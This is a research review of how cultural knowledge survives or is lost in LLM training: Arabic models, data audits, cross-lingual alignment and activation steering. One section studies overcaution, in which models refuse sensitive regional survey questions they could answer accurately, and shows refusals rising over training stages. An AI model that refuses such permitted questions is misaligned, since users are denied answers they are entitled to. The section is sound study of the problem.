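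Jais 2 had leading results on two general Arabic benchmarks among the open models its developers tested. Its training combined so many sources and stages that these results don't show how much the native material contributed. The developers also found that adding more instructions eventually stopped improving the models' ability to follow complex constraints.

### Separating refusals from wrong answers

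A model can also fail on a cultural question by refusing to answer it. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* that safety training often blocks answers that a model could have given accurately. They tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about values and opinions in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions were on subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality.

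They scored each answer $\hat{y}$ by its distance from the national average in the survey:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y_{\text{human}}|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

For example, if a country's average is 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, the score is $1 - 0.7/3 = 0.77$.

A refusal contains no number to score, so the researchers looked at the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers just before it began to write. They rescaled these to add up to 1 and used the average of the answers, weighted by probability, as the model's hidden answer. For example, if the probabilities were 0.7 for 1, 0.2 for 2 and 0.1 for 3, the hidden answer would be 1.4.

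On the sensitive questions, hidden answers scored 0.718 and openly given ones 0.690. Zahraei's team call this the "alignment veto", meaning that the model has an accurate answer but safety training stops it from giving it. The difference is real in their data but small, less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. It disappeared when they widened the set to 222 sensitive questions, although a measure that compares the full spread of answers still showed an effect.

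The comparison also involves different questions. Models refused most often on homosexuality, where they were fairly accurate when they did answer, but answered readily and inaccurately on gender equality. The hidden answers may therefore score higher because models tend to refuse questions they answer more accurately, rather than because a refusal hides a better answer than the model would give to the same question. The hidden answers also contained only weak information about the specific country, and a general expectation that people in the region are conservative would often be enough to score well.

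Human annotators checked a sample of 500 responses counted as refusals and found that 27% contained a substantive answer, often after a disclaimer. Removing such cases from the full data slightly widened the gap between hidden and open answers, so these errors don't explain the result.

### The wording and language of the question

The researchers asked each question in three ways: in a neutral form, addressed to the model as if it were a citizen of the country, and as a question about how an average citizen would respond. The table shows how often models refused to answer the sensitive questions.

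| Form of the question | English | Local language |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21.8% | not listed |
| "Imagine you are..." | 24.1% | 16.2% |
| "How would an average..." | 17.6% | 16.4% |

Asking about an average citizen also improved accuracy by 0.081 over the neutral form, compared with 0.031 for role-play. This form asks the model to report an opinion instead of adopting it, which may be why the model refuses less often. Although the model gets better at estimating the national average, it gets worse at showing how much people disagree.

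Using Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English lowered accuracy by 0.050 on average, and nearly every model did worse, including those made for Arabic. Zahraei and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects weaker cultural understanding in these languages or weaker language skills. In Arabic, part of the problem is that the models' answers vary too little by country. The models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. An analysis of three models' internal activity found strong signals for the Arabic language and much weaker ones for individual countries.

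That can't explain the drop in Persian and Turkish, which was larger even though each language was used for only one country. The models' weaker skills in those languages are a more likely explanation. The result also applies to survey opinions rather than facts. In CARE, GPT-4o and a large Qwen model generally answered cultural questions better in the local language than in English.

### Does safety training cause the refusals?

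The best evidence about training comes from OLMo 3, whose developers released the model after each stage. These are the results for the 32-billion-weight version on sensitive questions with role-play in English:

| Stage | Refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Instruction tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

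Refusals nearly quadrupled in the training stages after instruction tuning, while accuracy did not fall. This supports the claim that later training made the model less willing to answer without erasing what it knew. But DPO only returned refusals to roughly the base model's level. The largest increase came in the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program can check. That method usually teaches skills such as mathematics, so the increase may not be due to safety training.

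Other experiments changed the models' internal activity directly. Strengthening or removing a pattern associated with refusal moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, and without the pattern the model gave its hidden answer. A second experiment copied activity from a prompt about a country the model would discuss into a prompt about one it wouldn't. This changed the model's decision about whether to answer in 42 of 48 cases, but these cases covered only 8 questions and one model.

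These experiments show that a refusal can block an answer the model would otherwise give. They don't show which training examples produced the refusal. Testing that would require training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the preference data includes safety examples. Safety training doesn't make such refusals inevitable. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on sensitive questions and refused them hardly more often than harmless ones. ALLaM, a model made for Arabic, had the largest gap between the two refusal rates, at 37.6 points.

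Cultural datasets often leave out the subjects where cultural relevance matters most. CIDAR's reviewers avoided religion, and CARE excludes highly controversial questions. The experts working on Islamic norms did cover such subjects, and they too found that the models' faults included generic refusals.

### One dataset for many countries

Much of CIDAR's content is useful throughout the Arab world, including its grammar questions and many of its names, but social rules vary more between countries. ArabPref's examples treat alcohol as illegal in Kuwait and Libya, acceptable at licensed venues in Jordan, and widely accepted in Lebanon. Holding hands in public is discouraged in Egypt and generally fine in Lebanon. In Tunisia it is acceptable for married couples in cities, so even a national label is sometimes too broad.

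A few annotators can't cover this variety. Alyafeai and colleagues warn that reviewers tend to localise towards the country where they were born or live. In CARE, two Arab annotators wrote and rated the main data, and a third checked a sample. Their ratings agreed closely, but that doesn't establish what is normal across 22 countries.

ArabPref labels each example by country, which is better suited to norms, provided that local reviewers also check the training data. Its multiple-choice test averages only 45 questions per country in each language, so a score of 58% for one country has a margin of error of about 14 points, too wide to show which countries a model serves badly.

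Labels also don't help if the user never mentions a country. If someone asks in Standard Arabic whether to bring wine to a dinner, advice that works in Beirut could lead the user to break the law in Kuwait. The training data should include answers that ask where the dinner is.

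## Where cultural content is lost in the training data

Questions that depend on where the user lives, like the one about wine at dinner, are a small part of the data that many developers use for post-training. In *The Culture Funnel*, researchers at Cohere Labs measured this share by tagging 5.6 million records from public datasets, covering every stage of training from web text to reasoning exercises.

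### How the tags work

Command-A, an open model from Cohere, tagged each record for culture, subject and place, and each post-training request for the type of task as well. A separate program identified the language. These are the main values of the culture tag:

| Tag | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Which public practice is unusual in the Netherlands? |
| Dynamics | Write a formal e-mail to my boss in Korea. |
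| Preference | A British user regrets the Brexit vote and asks for the model's view. |
| Bias | A Japanese and a British friend come to a party. Who is the rude guest? |
| General culture | Add up the costs of a wedding in India, in rupees. |
| No culture | Talk in Korean. |

About 95% of translation requests received a cultural tag, even though naming a language isn't enough on its own for a request to be tagged. Based on the published figures, these translation requests make up about 28% of all requests tagged as cultural in the pooled post-training and chat data. Translating a sentence about croissants into French probably teaches a model little about France.

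The tagger read web documents in full but only the requests in post-training data. A long document has more chances to mention a holiday or a city than a one-line request, so part of the difference between stages may come from the method. The audit also misses any cultural content that native speakers put into their answers. If someone asks for a work e-mail and a Norwegian author answers with a short message that opens with "hei", the audit counts the record as having no cultural content.

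Three native speakers per language checked a sample of the tags in English, Hindi, Arabic, French, Korean and two written forms of Chinese. Their agreement with one another on culture, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. The tagger's agreement with their majority view ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Agreement on places was much higher, mostly 0.85 or more.

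The researchers argue that culture is ambiguous and that people disagree about it too. That defence is fair for large differences between datasets, but tags this noisy can't support conclusions about small ones. In a second check, the tagger gave the expected tag to between 68% and 100% of the prompts from four cultural benchmarks. This test was easier because the tagger's instructions included examples from the same benchmarks.

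### The share at each stage

| Dataset | Use | Records tagged | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pre-training | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training on worked reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Instruction tuning, written by volunteers | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI models | 2,910,000 | 23.9% |

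Cultural content drops most between web text and instruction data. From instruction data to preference data, the number of cultural records falls from about 182,000 to 11,000, but their share rises. The further decline that *The Culture Funnel* describes at this stage is therefore true only of the number of records.

The 65% figure for web text also overstates the share in a typical model's training data. The researchers sampled 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each of the other languages, so a small language counted as much as Spanish. English, code and mathematics usually take up far more of a real training corpus.

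Mathematics, which seldom involves culture, makes up 42% of the Dolci records and 89% of OpenThoughts. If the web text had the same mix of subjects as Dolci, its cultural share would fall from 65% to about 35%, so the mix can explain a little over half of the drop. The mix appears less important if the calculation is reversed, since giving Dolci the web's mix would raise its cultural share only to 26%. The rest of the drop occurs within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the tagger found culture in 88% of web documents but only 49% of Dolci requests.

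Aya's 68% is the most relevant figure for a team deciding whether to hire native authors, because volunteers around the world wrote the dataset's requests from scratch. Most of those requests had some cultural content, though the Tamil question about artificial intelligence did not. Authorship may not be the only reason Aya's result differs from Dolci's, because the two datasets also differ in subjects and purpose.

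Knowledge and general culture were the most common cultural tags in every dataset. Requests about how to behave in a particular situation were rarer, which may help explain why models do better on cultural trivia than on norms.

### Which countries the data covers

Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered, but the share of cultural records soon levelled off. A few places still dominated. Only one African, one South American and one North American country were among the 50 most common places in the web text. India was the most common, perhaps partly because each of its many languages contributed 10,000 documents.

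The imbalance also exists within languages. These are the most common places in cultural web documents whose location the tagger could identify:

| Language | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spain, 32% | Mexico, 13% | Argentina, 13% |
| Portuguese | Brazil, 74% | Portugal, 11% | United States, 1% |
| Arabic | Egypt, 19% | Saudi Arabia, 11% | Morocco, 6% |
| German | Germany, 63% | Austria, 9% | Switzerland, 6% |

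Mexico has more than twice Spain's population but less than half Spain's share of the Spanish-language documents. Bolivia isn't among the five countries with the largest shares. Adding more Spanish-language text with the same mix of countries would therefore do little to correct a model that gives Bolivians the answer for Spain.

### Further tuning on cultural records

One remedy for post-training data that contains too little culture is to tune a model on the cultural records alone. The researchers tried this with Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual instruct model with 3.35 billion weights. They translated 50,000 English requests from Dolci into 66 other languages, which gave 3.1 million records, and kept the 474,800 with a cultural tag, or roughly 7,000 different requests in up to 67 languages each. The cultural content was therefore limited to what the English set contained.

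In a second experiment, they tuned the Tiny Aya base model on all 3.1 million records, once without the tags and once with them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over languages. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes.

| Test | Tiny Aya Global | After tuning on cultural records | Base model, all records | Base model, all records with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
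| NormAd (social norms) | 70.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| BLEnD (everyday local facts) | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Global MMLU (exam subjects) | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| BBQ (bias) | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |

Tuning on the cultural records barely improved scores on the cultural tests, and mathematics scores fell by 5 points. The drop is unlikely to be chance, because it occurred in all eleven languages tested. This kind of loss is usually called catastrophic forgetting. Training changes the weights to fit the new data, which can undo what the model learned earlier.

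The focus on culture may not have caused the loss, though. Tuning a copy on the same number of randomly chosen records might have done just as much harm, but the researchers didn't test this. The base model tuned on the full set also scored 55.1 in mathematics, so this translated data may be less effective for learning mathematics than Tiny Aya's own training was.

### Adding tags to an unchanged mixture

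The tags worked better as labels than as a filter. The researchers added them to the end of each request and the beginning of each answer. A record asking for an e-mail to a boss in Korea might carry labels for "dynamics", "writing" and "Korea". They then removed all the labels from half the requests and about half of the labels from individual records at random. Instruction tuning trains the model on the answer, which now begins with labels, so the model learns to classify an unlabelled request before responding to it.

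This method might avoid forgetting because the other records stay in the training set. About 15% of the records were cultural, so the average loss per record is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = 0.15\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cultural}} + 0.85\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

When a model trains on a mix of cultural and other records, a change to the weights that helps with Korean e-mails but harms mathematics raises the loss on the other records, so training tends to reverse it. Training on the cultural records alone removes that part of the loss, so training no longer corrects changes that harm mathematics.

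With labels, the average mathematics score did not change and the NormAd score rose by 8 points. But the two experiments had different starting points. The labelled model was trained from a base model, so it had no earlier post-training to lose, and it scored 5 points below Tiny Aya Global in mathematics. Although the average mathematics score was stable, the Spanish score fell by 12 points and the Chinese score rose by almost 9.

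The NormAd gain depends on the prompt. When prompted to reason in writing before answering, the labelled version scored about 4 points lower than the unlabelled one, both in English and across languages. Perhaps the labels supply a short piece of reasoning that the model doesn't need when it already reasons at length. The labels also lowered the BLEnD score by a point, so they didn't help the model recall local facts. Every result comes from a single training run.

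Mixing in general data can also protect a model's general skills. In *CRAFT*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched English web text for passages with at least two regional keywords, such as "Merlion" and "National Day Parade" for Singapore. They used a small language model to turn each passage into a question and answer, then tuned the instruct version of Mistral 7B on 20,000 of these records and 50,000 general ones.

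Compared with the general records alone, the mixture raised the score on questions about Singapore from 62.6% to 68.3% and the MMLU score from 58.5% to 59.8%. Only about half of the Singapore gain was specific to Singapore, because adding records about the United States instead raised the same score to 65.3%. The facts in the source text evidently mattered, because the Singapore score reached only 64.2% when another model wrote the answers without seeing the passage.

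### One answer for every language

Cultural content can also disappear through cross-lingual alignment, which is training, or an adjustment when the model runs, that makes a model's internal processing of different languages more similar. Developers often want this because most models learn more facts from English than from other languages. If a model can state in English how much of the human body is water, it should be able to do so in Greek as well.

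The same process can do harm when the right answer depends on the country. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, give the example of a user who asks for the emergency number. The number is 911 in the United States, but someone asking in Greek probably needs 112. A model that has learned to give the English answer in every language could tell them to call 911. The researchers call this loss of local answers "cultural erasure".

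They measured both effects on the base version of Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. Global MMLU stood for knowledge that should be the same everywhere. For local knowledge they used BLEnD questions with the country removed, so that the language was the only clue to where the user lived. They compared four methods:

- **Translated instructions:** tuning on 6,000 English requests and answers, with machine translations into all six languages.
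- **Middle-layer alignment:** the same tuning, plus a loss that makes the model's internal activity similar for a sentence and its translation.
- **Cross-lingual optimisation:** a form of DPO in which the preferred answer is in the language of the request and the rejected one is the same answer in another language.
- **English steering:** no training, but an adjustment that pushes the model's internal activity towards its English pattern.

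| Method | Global MMLU | BLEnD without the country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| Translated instructions | 59.7 | 46.9 |
| Middle-layer alignment | 61.2 | 45.0 |
| Cross-lingual optimisation | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| English steering | 59.1 | 47.0 |

All four methods raised scores on Global MMLU, the general benchmark, and lowered them on BLEnD, the local one. The two methods that aligned the languages most directly changed both scores the most. During training, the models also became more likely to choose the American or British answer when it was among the options.

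The smaller differences are uncertain because the roughly 20,000 BLEnD items in each language are variations on the same 500 questions. Global MMLU is also an imperfect measure of universal knowledge, because many of its questions require knowledge of Western culture.

Choosing one country per language also affects the results. Spain represented Spanish and Algeria represented Arabic, so an answer that is right in Mexico or Egypt could count as wrong. Arabic had the largest drop under cross-lingual optimisation, from 38.9% to 31.7%. Some of that drop may be a shift from Algerian answers towards those of other Arab countries.

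### Steering the model back towards local answers

Han and colleagues propose a correction that needs no further training. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 48 in this case, and each produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took 100 BLEnD questions, recorded the activations with and without the country in the question, and averaged the differences:

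$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in S}\big(h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x')\big), \qquad \tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \gamma\, v_\ell$$

Here $x$ is a question that names the country, $x'$ is the same question without it, $S$ is the set of such pairs and $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. When the model answers a new question, the method multiplies the average difference $v_\ell$ by a strength $\gamma$ of 2 and adds the result to the model's activations.

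Local steering worked best at layer 28 and English steering at layer 20, so the proposed method, Surgical Steering, applies each at its best layer. On the model tuned with translated instructions, it raised the BLEnD score from 46.9% to 54.4% and the Global MMLU score from 59.7% to 60.1%. Local steering alone raised the BLEnD score about as much, to 54.5%.

The researchers conclude that alignment mostly suppresses cultural knowledge and destroys some of it. The size of the recovery is weaker evidence of suppression than it seems, because steering helped the unaligned model at least as much. The model aligned with cross-lingual optimisation scored 3.4 points below the unaligned model on BLEnD before steering and 4.5 points below it afterwards. Steering made local knowledge easier to access in both models but didn't undo the effect of alignment.

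The method may do little more than restore the "in Greece" that the researchers removed from the question. Stating the user's country in the prompt would supply the same information more simply, and it would also work for a Mexican who writes in Spanish.

Giving a local answer for each language can be a mistake. In an example from *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026), a model names Shakespeare when a British user writes in English and Cervantes when the same user writes in Spanish. Their preference tuning makes answers more consistent for a given user, and they report that it largely preserves cultural knowledge. Alignment can also spread such knowledge between languages. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) proposes training a model in a weaker language on its answers from the language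 where it is most consistent. Both methods still allow a model to give Greeks the Greek emergency number, provided that it knows where the user is.

### Regional questions in the last phase of pre-training

A developer can also add cultural data before post-training begins. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this at Alibaba during annealing, the final phase of pre-training. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on 10 billion tokens, with and without cultural material in the mixture. The material consisted of web text that a language model had rated highly and matched to the main country of the text's language, and multiple-choice questions about regional topics, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had divided into detailed lists of subtopics.

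| Test | Without cultural data | With cultural data |
|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| IndoMMLU (Indonesian exams) | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| TurkishMMLU (Turkish exams) | 60.1 | 64.0 |

All three scores rose, but the tests are multiple choice, like much of the added data, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format rather than new knowledge. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the web text from that of the synthetic questions, and it included no general test to show how much of the gain was specific to culture.

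The finished Marco-Mini model provides a partial check. Cultural web text and regional questions made up about 35% of the mixture in its last phase, which covered 500 billion tokens. During that phase, its average score rose by just under 2 points on cultural and regional tests and by about 0.6 on general multilingual tests. The difference, a little over 1 point, is only a rough estimate of the gain specific to culture, because the general average includes translation tests, which hardly changed. Scores on the three general exam tests rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points, almost as much as on the cultural ones, probably helped by the translated instructions and mathematics added in the same phase. English scores didn't fall.

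There are good reasons to expect cultural facts to work better in late pre-training than in instruction tuning. That 35% amounts to about 175 billion tokens, compared with roughly a million in the Norwegian instruction set, so the same fact can recur in many forms. General text in the mixture also limits forgetting. Jiang and colleagues' result shows that late pre-training is a workable place for cultural data, but they didn't try the same data in instruction tuning, so we can't tell whether it is the best place.

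### Applying these results to a single language

None of these experiments tuned a model in a single non-English language or compared native with translated instructions. The closest is an extra run in which the Cohere researchers tuned Tiny Aya Global on cultural records in English only. Mathematics scores fell by 7.3 points on average, compared with 5.0 for the multilingual version, and Global MMLU fell by 3.0 points, compared with 1.6. The English run went through its data six times instead of twice, so repetition may explain the larger drops. A team with a few thousand native instructions might also repeat them, so it would help to track a general test during tuning.

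A team that commissions its own data can choose the subjects, so its data needn't have as low a cultural share as Dolci. That low share matters more to a team that starts from a vendor's instruct model or adds a public set to its native records. But *The Culture Funnel* covers only public data, not vendors' own mixtures. It also doesn't establish how much cultural data is enough, or to what extent later stages overwrite what a model learned in pre-training.

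The alignment results are harder to apply to a model tuned only on Danish. Most of the damage in Gemma came from training it to give the same answer in six languages, which tuning on Danish alone doesn't directly do. Translated instructions could still introduce American answers, but the Gemma model tuned on them learned from seven languages at once, so its small loss on BLEnD doesn't show what Danish records alone would have done.

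Most users of a Danish-language model live in Denmark, so a model that defaults to the Danish emergency number will usually be right. Spanish and Arabic speakers live in many different countries, so a model for either group can't rely on a single country as the default, even if it only ever answers in one language.
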